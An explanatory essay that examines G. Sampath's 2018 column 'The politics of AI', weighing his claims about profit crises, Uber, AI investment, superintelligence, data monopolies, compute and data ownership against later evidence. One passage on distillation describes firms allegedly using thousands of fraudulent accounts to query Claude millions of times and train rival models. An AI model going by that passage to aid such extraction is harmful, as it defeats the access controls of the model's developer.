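# G. Sampath on AI, Big Tech and the concentration of capitalist power

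## Why Sampath sees AI as a new stage of capitalism

G. Sampath is a Delhi-based journalist and author who works for the Indian daily newspaper The Hindu, which published his opinion article "The politics of AI" in early 2018. He argues that artificial intelligence (AI) is the newest way for large companies to earn profits, and that it depends on data which ordinary people supply without proper payment. He says citizens should worry about who controls that data rather than about machines that might outthink them.

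The Bangalore Literature Festival's speaker page, *G Sampath*, lists him as the paper's Podcasts Editor and Social Affairs Editor, and as the writer of a satirical Sunday column, "Allegedly". According to Manthan's *G Sampath, Author & Journalist*, he was earlier Books Editor at Daily News and Analysis and a columnist for Livemint, and has written on labour rights, welfare and caste conflict. He is a social affairs commentator with an interest in labour, not an economist or a computer scientist. "The politics of AI" is a newspaper column of about a thousand words that covers fifty years of economic history and cites one book and one market forecast in support.

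Sampath has returned to technology as a host of The Hindu's podcast *In Focus*, which he was still presenting in late November 2025. A September 2024 episode covered a Brazilian court's ban on Elon Musk's social media platform, which raised the question of whether a multinational can operate in a country without obeying its laws. In April 2025, in *What does Generative AI mean for the working classes?* (2025), he and the historian Jason Resnikoff discussed whether AI that produces text and images continues the long history of automation and deskilling. The views attributed to Sampath here come from the 2018 article, not from the questions he asked as a host.

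Sampath does not number the steps of his argument. Set out in order, they are roughly these:

1. Since the 1970s capitalism has repeatedly needed new sources of profit. It found them in finance and global markets, then in digital technology. AI is the next phase, as the scale of investment in it shows.
2. AI runs on data. Platforms, i.e. businesses that stand between groups of users and record their dealings with one another, collect that data and quickly build monopolies.
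3. Companies charge for AI services that users' data made possible, while the users surrender the data without due compensation.
4. AI will eliminate many skilled service jobs and create few new ones, yet it cannot do without people, because only people can supply the data.
5. Superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability in nearly every respect, is unlikely and is not the pressing danger.

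He concludes that companies should have to pay for personal data and that citizens must exercise political control over its use. He warns that otherwise most of humanity risks becoming "little more than hyper-connected sheep".

### From the profit crisis to AI

Sampath begins his history with what he calls a crisis of profitability in the 1970s, when companies were earning less relative to the capital they had invested. He says "the global elite had no doubts" about the remedy, which was financialisation and globalisation. Financialisation is the growing role of lending, investment and asset prices in generating an economy's profits. Globalisation, in the sense relevant to his argument, let capital move freely across borders in search of the highest return. Owners could now buy state-owned enterprises cheaply and shift work to places where wages were lower.

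This remedy created another problem. Workers are also customers, so if wages make up a smaller share of what an economy produces, households have less to spend. (Sampath's phrase is "a diminishing share of wages in profits", which makes little sense literally, since wages and profits are separate shares of the same income.) Demand held up only because consumers borrowed more, which increased financialisation.

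Digitalisation came in the 1990s, moving economic activity onto software and networks, where it leaves a usable record. Sampath argues that global finance had opened markets everywhere, and digital technology gave companies the practical means to enter them. It also left them with data, which he calls the "oil" of the networked economy. AI turns this by-product into something a company can sell, which is why he sees it as a new phase of capitalism and not just a new product.

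Economists largely agree that profit rates in the United States, western Europe and Japan were lower in the 1970s than in the 1960s. It is less clear whether this amounted to a crisis of the system. Martin Feldstein and Lawrence Summers examined post-war American figures in *Is the Rate of Profit Falling?* (1977) and found no long-run decline, only a run of poor years that might prove temporary.

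The causes are even more contested. Andrew Glyn and Bob Sutcliffe, in *British Capitalism, Workers and the Profits Squeeze* (1972), argued that strong unions pushed wages up while foreign competition kept companies from raising prices. The historian Robert Brenner, in *The Economics of Global Turbulence* (2006), blamed overcapacity, arguing that American, German and Japanese manufacturers had together built more plant than they could use profitably in world markets. Other economists point to the oil shocks and slower productivity growth.

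Sampath concedes that opinions differ on why profitability fell, but the disagreement bears directly on his claim that the neo-liberal turn "helped solve the problem of falling rates of profit". If high wages were squeezing profits, moving work to cheaper countries is an obvious cure. But if the trouble was too many manufacturers competing in the same world market, globalisation made things worse by adding more of them. Brenner held that profitability never properly recovered, and so did Nick Srnicek, whose book *Platform Capitalism* (2016) Sampath cites. Srnicek argues that capital turned to data because manufacturing had been in long decline, whereas Sampath argues that digitalisation rescued the economy from the side effects of the neo-liberal turn.

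The sociologist Greta Krippner, in *Capitalizing on Crisis* (2011), traced American financialisation to politicians who were trying to avoid difficult choices over inflation and scarce credit. On her account, they freed financial markets so they would not have to decide who would go without, and did not foresee the result. The result is no less useful to owners of capital for being unforeseen, but her account is hard to reconcile with the idea of an elite that had no doubts about the solution.

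The claim about wages has stronger support. In *The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (2014), Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman found that labour's share of corporate income had fallen by about five percentage points worldwide since the early 1980s. They attributed roughly half of the fall to cheaper investment goods, especially computers, which led companies to replace workers with equipment. This complicates Sampath's sequence, because digital technology would then be one reason wages fell behind as well as the "saviour" that arrived afterwards.

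Sampath's account of debt best fits the United States, where household debt roughly doubled relative to income between 1980 and 2007. It fits India less well. India opened its economy in 1991 because it was running out of foreign exchange, and its consumers had not been relying on credit cards. Sampath writes about capitalism in general, but his history mostly covers rich countries.

Sampath can still make the more modest claim that investors with large pools of capital have been looking for high returns for several decades and have put much of that capital into digital companies. This is enough to explain why AI drew money so quickly, but it does not show that AI had to come next.

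### Uber as the model case

Sampath calls Uber, the ride-hailing company, "the perfect example" of what happens when financialisation, globalisation and digitalisation come together. Investors covered its huge losses for years, which allowed it to offer rides at prices that local taxi trades could not match in cities around the world. Uber owned data about customers and their journeys, and an algorithm that used the data, but it owned no vehicles and employed no drivers.

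The example had a weakness when he wrote this, because Uber had never made money from its operations. A company that sells rides below cost might be the future of capitalism or just a bad business. Srnicek leaned towards the second view. He classed Uber among the "lean" platforms, which own very little, and doubted that many of them would survive once cheap capital ran out.

Uber had accumulated losses of more than $30 billion by the end of 2022. In 2023 it reported its first annual operating profit as a listed company, about $1.1 billion, followed by about $2.8 billion in 2024. On the face of it, this supports Sampath's argument, since it shows that investors can finance years of losses, change a market, and profit afterwards.

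It is harder to say whether the data caused this. Uber also cut its subsidies, raised fares, expanded food delivery and sold advertising, and a company could do most of that without an exceptional amount of commuting data. The best evidence for Sampath's reading comes from Britain. In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), Reuben Binns and colleagues at Oxford analysed about 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers, before and after Uber began using an algorithm that varied fares and pay from trip to trip. Uber's median cut of the fare rose from about 25% to 29%, and the drivers' hourly earnings fell. This proprietary algorithm appears to shift income from workers to the company, much as Sampath describes.

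Other parts of the example now look weaker. Uber sold its Chinese business to a local rival in 2016 and its South-East Asian business to another in 2018, after expensive price wars in both regions. Those rivals also had data and patient investors. The claim that Uber "employed no drivers" was always partly a legal position, and in 2021 the UK Supreme Court held that its drivers were workers entitled to the minimum wage and paid holidays.

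The model did spread, however, in a way that Sampath does not discuss. Vipra (2024), writing in *Economic & Political Weekly*, argues that gig platforms made casual work respectable, and that more traditional employers now monitor staff closely and pay by the task instead of by the month or the hour. If this is right, Uber matters as much for how it organised labour as for what it knew about commuters.

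### What the spending shows

Sampath uses spending and investment to argue that AI matters to capitalism as a whole. He cites an estimate by International Data Corporation, a market research firm, that worldwide spending on AI solutions would reach $57.6 billion by 2021. He adds that most of the investment was coming from the Big Five, his name for Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook (now Meta) and Microsoft. He concludes that it is "clear that AI is critical for future profitability".

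The forecast covers what customers will spend on AI products, which is some evidence of demand. The remark about the Big Five is about what the sellers invest, which is evidence only of what they hope for or fear, since a company may also invest heavily to avoid falling behind its rivals. Many investors in railways in the 1840s and in fibre-optic cable in the 1990s lost money even though they were right that the technology would change the economy.

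The forecast has held up very well as a sign of where capital was heading. The bank UBS projected AI spending of $375 billion for 2025 and $500 billion for 2026, according to The Hindu's *Is the Artificial Intelligence boom a bubble?*, an episode hosted by Areena Arora. UBS may not have counted quite the same spending as International Data Corporation, but the order of magnitude is not in doubt. Sampath's inference does not address whether the boom is a bubble, meaning investment at prices that later earnings cannot justify.

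The accounts of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, contain evidence for both sides of the dispute. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026). It made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit in the second quarter, and mainly blamed expensive short-term contracts for compute, the chips and data centres needed to train and run AI models. It also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments.

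Someone who denies there is a bubble can point first to revenue. Customers would not pay twelve times as much as a year earlier for a product they had no use for. The operating loss is about 3% of revenue, a far smaller share than at the early Uber, and longer contracts might remove the cause the company gives for it. Most of the $23.3 billion net loss in the same quarter was an accounting charge on convertible notes.

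A sceptic would look instead at the $895 billion in commitments, which is about thirteen years of Anthropic's revenue at the third quarter's rate. The company can meet them only if it keeps growing fast for a long time, and its quarter-on-quarter growth had already slowed from about 144% to about 47%. It is also unclear whether customers are earning a return. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), the share of companies that reported any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%. The writer Ed Zitron was among the first to call AI a bubble. In *AI’s Biggest Skeptic Sees a Bubble*, Bateman and Zitron (2025) debated what would follow if investors had bet wrongly, including a possible stock market crash and recession. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Bubble + The Productivity Paradox + India’s AI Summit* locates the danger more narrowly in one company, OpenAI,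 and in whether American capital markets can keep financing it until the revenue arrives.

On balance, the 2026 figures show that demand for AI is real and very large. They do not show whether that demand will repay what companies have promised to spend, and Sampath's use of the word "profitability" depends on this. In Fair Observer's *Making Sense of the AI Boom*, Mehra distinguishes between identifying a transformative technology and buying into it at a price that can produce sustainable returns.

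Even without a bubble, AI could transform production and still disappoint as a source of profit, because innovators usually keep very little of the value they create. William Nordhaus, in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), estimated that they captured about 2% of it between 1948 and 2001, while most of the rest went to consumers through lower prices. AI's owners would need protection from competition to avoid this outcome, and Sampath thinks control of data gives them that protection.

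A crash would not necessarily undermine Sampath's argument, either. Mehra worries about the corporate borrowing and illiquid private-credit funds behind the boom, which are examples of financialisation as Sampath uses the term. The losses would also reach people who never bought shares in an AI company. Deccan Chronicle reported that the governor of India's central bank has warned that a sharp fall in technology stocks abroad could spill over into India. The newspaper described a possible sequence in which foreign investors withdraw, the rupee weakens, imports cost more, and multinationals slow their hiring in Bengaluru and Hyderabad. The AIDEM's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an essay whose subtitle calls AI "The Next Stage of Digital Capitalism", describes a similar fear that the contest will disrupt the economy whether the companies win or lose.

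### Why he sets superintelligence aside

"The politics of AI" opens with two film villains, the computer HAL 9000 and Agent Smith of *The Matrix*. Sampath thinks such figures have taken over public discussion of AI, and he wants to set them aside before he turns to economics. He accepts that machines will keep surpassing people "in specific domains such as medical diagnosis and facial recognition", but he thinks AI is unlikely to match human intelligence in all respects. He argues that human intelligence depends on a body refined by millions of years of evolution, and that technology cannot reproduce this.

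The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a similar argument in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He held that much human understanding depends on having a body and coping with a physical world, and that no set of formal rules could capture it. But Sampath confuses how an ability arises with what it can achieve. Even if no machine ever thinks as an evolved animal does, a machine might still do what the animal does, or do it better, just as aircraft fly without flying the way birds do. To reach his conclusion, Sampath would have to show that some important tasks can only be done in the human way, and the article does not attempt this.

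Events since then have made the phrase "specific domains" harder to defend. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). He found the proof with Claude and guided much of the approach. Anthropic had already reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) that another Claude model, without human input, found the core of an algorithm that overturned a standard assumption about the difficulty of logic problems.

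Sampath could reply that mathematics is a specific domain in which a body is of little help. That is fair, but the systems he had in mind in 2018 did one job each, whereas Claude also writes software and drafts letters.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) introduced a better test of breadth. It gave AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid human professionals to do, and counted how often the agents' work was at least as good. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). The model still fell short on most projects, and all of them were work that a person can do at a computer, so the test does not cover jobs such as nursing or plumbing. Sampath's claim that AI will not match people in every respect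 therefore still stands, but his boundary between a few narrow tasks and general competence no longer holds.

Superintelligence can also be set aside on other grounds. In *Beyond Superintelligence* (Singh and Kapoor, 2025), the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor describes AI as a "normal technology", comparable to electricity or the internet, whose effects will unfold gradually over decades. His claim is about how slowly institutions absorb new tools, so it does not depend on what a machine can do without a body, and a jump in a test score does not refute it. It would also have served Sampath's purpose better, since electricity, too, raised the question of who should own the supply.

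His political conclusion does not depend on either argument. He says the danger exists "even without the rise of a 'superintelligence'". It requires only that AI be valuable and that a few companies control what it is made from, and both could be true of systems much weaker than those of 2026. Arundhati Roy (2026) made a related argument in *Apocalypse Now and Then*, an October essay that presents AI as capitalism's "final destination". She holds that warnings of extinction add to the power of the companies' owners, while critics of the damage already under way go unheard.

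If Sampath is wrong about superintelligence, ownership matters more, because the owners would control something far more powerful than a search engine. But he could no longer call superintelligence a distraction, because citizens who controlled every database would still have to ask whether anyone could control the machine.

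## How data is said to give a few companies control of AI

In his column for The Hindu, Sampath describes a loop through which data protects AI's owners from competition. A company records what people do on its platform and trains algorithms on those records. The service improves and more people join until the platform has a monopoly, which brings in still more data. Eventually the company can sell AI services "for which, unlike online search or social networking, you have to pay". Critics call this data extraction, meaning that a company collects and uses records of people's behaviour for its own gain.

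### One search, step by step

Suppose a woman in Pune asks Google why her scooter won't start in the rain. Google is the intermediary between her, the websites that might have the answer and the garages that pay to advertise. It records her question, the links it showed her, the one she clicked and whether she came straight back to try another, which suggests the page didn't help. Google trains its ranking software on huge numbers of these records, so the next person with the same problem sees a better page first. Better results keep people on Google, which gives it more searches to learn from.

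Judge Amit Mehta examined this part of the loop in *United States v. Google* (2024), where he ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. Google handled about 90% of American queries. One of its ranking systems learned from thirteen months of user data, which Microsoft's Bing would have needed more than seventeen years to match. But Google bought a good part of the traffic that fed the loop. Mehta found that in 2021 alone it paid $26.3 billion to be the default search engine on other companies' phones and browsers.

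Having more data does not always lead to a monopoly. In November 2025 another American judge, James Boasberg, ruled that Meta had no monopoly in social networking, largely because people were spending so much time on TikTok and YouTube. Facebook knew more about its users' friendships than any other company, but it still lost some of their attention to TikTok, a newcomer.

Google's work on speech is an example of the last step, in which a company sells what it has learned. From 2007 to 2010 it ran a free telephone directory in the United States called GOOG-411. Marissa Mayer, then a Google vice-president, said in 2007 that the company's real reason for running it was to collect voices for speech recognition. Google now charges businesses for speech recognition.

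Still, recorded speech is unusually good material for building a speech product. Clicks on pages about scooters help Google rank those pages, but they are much less useful for training a model to write software. A monopoly in search can become a monopoly in AI only if the search records are useful far beyond search, and Sampath does not show that they are.

### What Sampath takes from Srnicek

Sampath credits Srnicek, a political economist, with the idea that platforms are "the digital equivalent of oil rigs". In *Platform Capitalism*, Srnicek writes that companies extract data from its natural source, users' activities, and refine it "just like oil". He calls platforms "an extractive apparatus for data". A platform can record so much because it owns the system through which other people deal with one another. Google sees every search, whereas a kettle maker learns almost nothing about how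 buyers use its kettles.

Srnicek attributes the drift towards monopoly mainly to network effects, which make a service more valuable to each user as others join. He adds, as Sampath does not, that platforms use profits from one service to offer another cheaply or free, as Google does with email, and so draw in users whom they can observe. In *The challenges of platform capitalism*, an article for the British think tank IPPR, he uses the need for data to explain why a search company would invest in self-driving cars and household devices. He also expects the big platforms to enter one another's markets, so he predicts fierce competition among a few giants as well as monopoly.

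Comparing data to oil helps explain extraction but is misleading about ownership. Once someone burns a barrel of oil, nobody else can use it, whereas any number of companies can train on the same page of text. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti focus on this difference in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (2020), and argue that companies may hoard data for fear that a rival would use it to replace them. So a company with a lot of data has power over AI only if it can keep others from getting the same data or an equally good substitute.

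More data is also worth less and less after a certain point. In *Data, Compute, Labour* (2020), Srnicek reports the sceptics' argument that for most purposes it hardly matters whether a model is 94% or 95% accurate.

### Advertising and training

Sampath's main evidence of concentration is advertising. He writes that in 2017 Facebook and Google took 25% of the world's advertising revenue and 60% of online advertising, though neither produced any content.

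Alphabet and Meta's share of the whole advertising market has grown a great deal. In their annual accounts for 2025, Alphabet reported about $295 billion in advertising revenue and Meta about $196 billion. The research firm WARC expects world advertising spending to grow by 11.9% to $1.34 trillion in 2026, according to Podnews' *Global advertising spend surges 11.9% to $1.34trn this year despite consumer caution* (2026). That implies a total of roughly $1.2 trillion for 2025, of which the two companies took about 41%. This share is approximate because Alphabet's revenue includes money that it passes on to websites carrying its advertisements.

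Alphabet, Amazon and Meta take nearly 60% of all advertising revenue outside China, according to WARC figures reported in Spot and Web's *Pubblicità mondiale a 1.340 miliardi di dollari* (2026). Rijo's *WARC forecasts social media ad spend gains 21.3% to $394.6bn in 2026* (2026) reports that publishing, which includes Sampath's own industry, newspapers, is expected to shrink by 2.4% in a year when the whole market grows by almost 12%.

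The online advertising duopoly Sampath described, Google and Facebook, has weakened. The research firm Insider Intelligence estimated that their share of the American digital advertising market peaked at 54.7% in 2017 and fell to 48.4% in 2022 as Amazon and TikTok grew. Much of the lost share went to Amazon, which is also one of Sampath's Big Five.

He then makes the bolder claim that the "data-collecting spree" is about training algorithms, not selling data or aiming advertisements better. The companies' accounts do not support this. Advertising brought in about 73% of Alphabet's revenue in 2025 and about 98% of Meta's. In the first quarter of 2016, according to Srnicek, the figures were 89.0% for Google and 96.6% for Facebook. Alphabet has moved some way towards charging its users directly, but Meta has hardly done so. Alphabet's cloud division brought in about $59 billion in 2025, or 15%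 of the company's revenue, but that includes storage and office software as well as AI.

Sampath could fairly answer that advertising now runs on trained algorithms, but that makes training and targeting parts of the same business, and he was wrong to set one against the other. Mark Zuckerberg told investors in July 2025 that a new AI model had increased the purchases and other responses that advertisements produced by about 5% on Instagram and 3% on Facebook. Meta has also trained its general AI models on public posts, and since December 2025 it has used people's conversations with its chatbot to choose which advertisements they see. Sampath expected companies to use free services to build AI that they could charge for, but Meta's free chatbot helps it sell advertisements.

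### Aadhaar as a pipeline

Sampath extends the oil comparison to Aadhaar, the Indian government's identity system, which links a 12-digit number to a resident's fingerprints, iris scans and photograph. He calls it an attempt to "run a single pipeline through multiple oil rigs" and so gain free and unlimited access to personal data.

A bank, a phone network and a taxi app each hold records about one part of a person's life, normally under their own customer numbers. If they all use the Aadhaar number, anyone who obtains the three sets of records can easily join them. The danger Sampath describes comes from this joining, since the central database has no list of a person's journeys or purchases. Critics see the state as a platform, and so does Nandan Nilekani, the technology billionaire who led the creation of Aadhaar. The Caravan's *The Bangalore Ideology* (2023) recounts that he wrote in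 a 2015 book with Viral Shah that "the fundamental nature of government is a platform".

India's Supreme Court restricted the flow of Aadhaar data in September 2018, a few months after Sampath's article. According to *Digitalisation AI and society*, the majority limited Aadhaar to welfare payments, while the minority found the whole scheme unconstitutional. The majority also let the government require the number for income tax, but it struck down the provision that let private companies demand Aadhaar under a contract and ended the compulsory linking of Aadhaar to bank accounts and mobile phones.

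Parliament and the government have since reopened much of this access. A 2019 amendment allowed banks and phone companies to use Aadhaar to verify the identity of customers who consent. In January 2025 the government changed its rules so that private companies in fields such as online shopping, travel and health could apply to use it too. These companies need approval and the customer's consent, and they receive confirmation of identity or a few personal details. This is much less than an "endless stream" of data, and it does not give a company the records of other companies. Sampath was right that businesses would want to connect to the system and that the state would help them, but he overstated the data they would get from it.

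India's public payments network, the Unified Payments Interface, fits his image better. It is a shared pipe, but two apps, Walmart's PhonePe and Google Pay, handled more than 80% of its transactions in 2025, and they can see how much their customers pay and to whom.

### Building AI without a platform

OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to compete in AI even though neither had a search engine, a social network or an online shop when they started. This is evidence against the claim that control of user data brings control of AI. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown and colleagues, 2020) describes the data OpenAI used to train GPT-3. About 60% of the training mix came from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. The rest came from Wikipedia, two collections of books, and pages that Reddit users had linked to. As Sampath would expect, ordinary people had written nearly all of it,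 but OpenAI did not need to own the places where they wrote it.

*Data Focus and Control of Digital Infrastructures* reasonably objects that scraped text is mostly useful for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Scraped text is less useful for the later stages that turn the model into a helpful assistant. Those stages need examples of good answers and people's judgments of them, which companies with huge numbers of users are well placed to collect.

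OpenAI got round this by hiring about 40 contractors to write and rank answers, as Long Ouyang and colleagues described in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022). People preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. ChatGPT followed in November 2022, and its users have supplied OpenAI with conversations ever since. The loop does exist here, but OpenAI had the product before it had the users' data.

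Distillation is another way around the data barrier. A company puts many questions to a strong model and trains its own model on the answers, so it gets some of what the strong model learned without seeing the original data. In *Alpaca* (Taori and colleagues, 2023), Stanford researchers collected 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model for less than $500 and used them to train a small Meta model to follow instructions in much the same way. The result was far weaker than OpenAI's best models but much better than the model they started with.

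Leading companies complain of the same method being used on a much larger scale. In *Detecting and Preventing Distillation Attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If the accusation is true, a company that sells access to its model gives away part of its advantage, which is the reverse of the last step in Sampath's loop. But a company that relies on distillation needs a stronger model to copy, so the method is better for keeping close to the leaders than for overtaking them.

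Some evidence since 2023 supports Sampath, because the open web is becoming less open. Shayne Longpre and colleagues found in *Consent in Crisis* (2024) that in a single year websites had closed off more than a quarter of the most important sources in a widely used collection of training text. A newcomer in 2026 cannot simply gather text from the web as OpenAI did in 2020. Google is in a stronger position, since few publishers can risk blocking the crawler that puts them in its search results. Exclusive data licences would make it even harder for newcomers to compete, but the best-known deals are not exclusive. Reddit, for example, licensed its users' posts to both Google and OpenAI in 2024. These deals favour companies that can pay, whose advantage comes as much from capital as from data.

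Distribution may help the incumbents more than any stock of old records. Google can put its Gemini model in front of everyone who uses its search engine or an Android phone, and Meta can do the same with its own model in WhatsApp. Apple has more than two billion devices in use, but in January 2026 it agreed to base the next version of its assistant, Siri, on Gemini. So one of the Big Five controlled access to an enormous number of people and still had to get its AI from another. Apple deliberately collects less data than Google does, however, so its case is not a clean test of Sampath's theory.

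### The case for compute and capital

By 2020 Srnicek no longer put data first. He wrote that the monopolisation of AI was "not just – or even primarily – a data issue", and gave at least as much weight to compute and skilled labour. A company with more compute can run more experiments, retrain its models sooner and try ideas that others don't yet have the resources to test. It also attracts researchers who know how to use that compute. Amazon, Microsoft and Google spent $73.5 billion on capital equipment in 2019, and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, spent nearly £400 million on staff in 2018.

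One of his examples separates data from compute. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program, learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games. It needed no user data, yet Srnicek cites an estimate that it cost $35 million to train. DeepMind published the result in October 2017, a few months before Sampath wrote that AI could not survive without human data. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a computer can check its own results, as it can in much of mathematics and programming. Sampath's claim is much stronger for most things people ask a chatbot, where a computer cannot check its results this way.

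Other writers treat the causes together. Verdegem (2022), in *Dismantling AI capitalism*, names data extraction, the hiring of talent and the concentration of compute, and The India Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and its Discontents-II* (2021) also stresses the need for both data and computing power. China offers a way to find out which of these is scarcest. It has more internet users than any other country and platforms as large as America's, and the investor Kai-Fu Lee argued in *AI Superpowers* (2018) that this abundance of data would be a major advantage. But American export controls restrict the advanced chips that China can buy or make.

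Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated the computing power of one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. Working for the research group Epoch AI, they counted and measured the cooling units visible in satellite images to estimate how much electricity the buildings could use, and they used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside. Their estimate was equivalent to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power. Even at the top of the range, the Chinese site would have only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity.

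According to a list from Epoch AI, the largest known AI data centre in August 2024 was about the size of Horinger, and the size of the largest has doubled every seven months since. Broader comparisons also show China behind the United States. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's total compute. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts the US share of the performance of the world's AI supercomputers at about 75% and China's at 15%.

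If user data were the scarce resource, Chinese companies should be at least level with American ones, and they are not. Differences in compute do not fully explain the gap, because the two countries' models differ much less than their data centres do. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. Better methods, published research and distillation evidently make up for a good deal of missing hardware. Lack of compute seems to be the main obstacle to leading the field but a much smaller obstacle to following closely.

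For most companies the barrier is also financial. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that even the Chinese site has cost $6.4 billion so far. A start-up has to raise such sums from investors or rent the machines from someone who already has them. Anthropic has done both. Amazon and Google own stakes in it, and it uses data centres belonging to Amazon and SpaceX. Microsoft likewise owns a stake in OpenAI and supplies it with cloud services. Anthropic and OpenAI entered the market without a platform, but some of the Big Five now profit from their success.

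Sampath's conclusion about concentration is therefore stronger than his explanation of it. User data still protects Google's position in search, and it helped to produce the advertising profits that Alphabet and Meta are now spending on data centres. This indirect route from data to money to compute explains their power over AI more convincingly than exclusive possession of data does. It also allows for owners Sampath did not name, such as Nvidia and SpaceX, whose position depends on chips and capital. By comparison, Sadowski's *The Internet of Landlords* treats platforms as rentiers and data extraction as only one of three ways they capture value, alongside enclosure and the convergence of capital.

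Controlling the data does not necessarily mean controlling the AI. Srnicek therefore warned in 2020 that if governments forced technology companies to open up their data but did nothing about hardware, the largest ones might gain more free data while everyone else trained their models on Amazon's servers.

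## Who should own the data and control AI

The people who supplied the data might deserve some of the money even if compute matters more than data in deciding who leads in AI. Sampath thinks they do, because they create the data through their own activity. In his column for The Hindu, he adds that charging for AI services built on this data often borders on rent-seeking, which means earning income by controlling something others need without producing more of it. He therefore argues that users should get a share of the profits, and proposes a "new data ownership regime", rules that would give people a property claim over their data so that companies must pay to use it.

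### Whether a search is work

AI companies plainly depend on things that people wrote and did, but it is less obvious that those people were working. NewsClick describes scraped material, such as answers on the programming site Stack Overflow and drawings on DeviantArt, as the intellectual labour of masses of people. That is a fair description of an answer that took someone an hour to write, but a poor one of the search by the woman in Pune who asks Google about her scooter. She wants to get to her office, and would have typed the same words if Google had kept no record of them.

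By-products can still be worth money, and a sawmill is entitled to sell its sawdust because it owned the log. To make the same argument about data, Sampath would have to assume that people already own the records of what they do, which is what a data ownership regime is supposed to establish.

Sampath also says that a user is "continually reproducing her physical self" so that she can go on producing data. This argument is too broad, because it would count even eating as a service to Google.

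The claim is strongest for people Sampath does not mention, who prepare data for a living. The Loop's *The invisible labour behind 'intelligent' machines* describes workers who draw boxes around bodies in pictures to teach a model to recognise them. OpenAI used Kenyan workers, hired through a company called Sama, to label abusive text for less than $2 an hour, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). The Statesman's *Ethics of AI and the edge of expression* describes workers who wear cameras that record their movements so that machines can imitate them, and those who fear losing their jobs cannot really refuse. All of these people are clearly working, but they most need better pay and the power to refuse, which labour law can provide without anyone owning data.

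### Living labour, dead labour and value

Sampath writes that AI replaces living labour with dead labour but cannot cut the link between labour and economic value. In Karl Marx's terms, living labour is the work people are doing now, and dead labour is past work stored in machines and other capital.

Suppose a hospital trains a model on 100,000 scans that its radiologists have already read. In Marx's terms, the radiologist on duty tonight is living labour, while the old reports, the engineers' code and the chips are dead labour. Marx held that only living labour adds new value, and that a machine passes on the value of the work that went into making it, a little at a time as it wears out. In neoclassical economics, the standard modern approach, prices depend on what buyers will pay and how scarce a thing is, and machines contribute to production just as workers do.

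Sampath's evidence for the link is that AI needs data from people. This shows that human activity is necessary to AI, but not that it creates all the value or what share it has earned. AI also needs electricity, but that doesn't make electricity the source of all its value. The market price of an input depends on how much difference it would make if its owner withdrew it. Google would not notice if one user withdrew her data, but it would have very little left to train on if all of them did. So users may have a strong claim as a group even though each has almost no bargaining power. This is a better argument for collective payment than any in Marx's theory of value.

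Synthetic data, meaning examples generated by a program, might weaken even the group's position. In *Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023), Suriya Gunasekar and colleagues trained a small coding model partly on textbooks and exercises written by another model, and it outperformed many much larger models. But Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) that when each generation of a model learns from the last one's output, rare cases disappear first and the text eventually becomes nonsense. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that developers could avoid this by keeping the original human data in the mix.

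AI may therefore need the existing stock of human writing more than a constant supply of new writing, except on subjects that change, such as news and prices. This is a problem for Sampath's view of people as AI's permanent suppliers. Because the stock is dead labour, the people who created it could still ask for payment, but they could no longer press their claim by threatening to stop writing.

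### Whether free services already pay for the data

Google and Facebook users do get something in return for their data. In *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being* (2019), Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up various online services. The median for search engines was about $17,500 a year. By that estimate, users already get far more value from Google than it earns by showing them advertisements.

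This shows that the bargain is worth taking, but not that it is fair. People also value drinking water far above its price, but that doesn't justify letting water companies charge whatever they like. Some of the value is also somewhat illusory, because people may use a service mainly because everyone else does. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues, in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), found that American students wanted $59 on average to leave TikTok for four weeks while their fellow students stayed, but would have paid $28 for everyone, themselves included, to leave. Free search also doesn't compensate someone who put her recipes on her own website and never used the chatbot trained on them.

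The charge of rent-seeking is harder to defend. An AI company makes something that did not exist before, unlike a landlord who fences off a spring. Competition has also been driving prices down. Epoch AI estimated in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025) that the price of a given level of performance was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. A company living mainly on rent would not normally have to cut its prices so fast.

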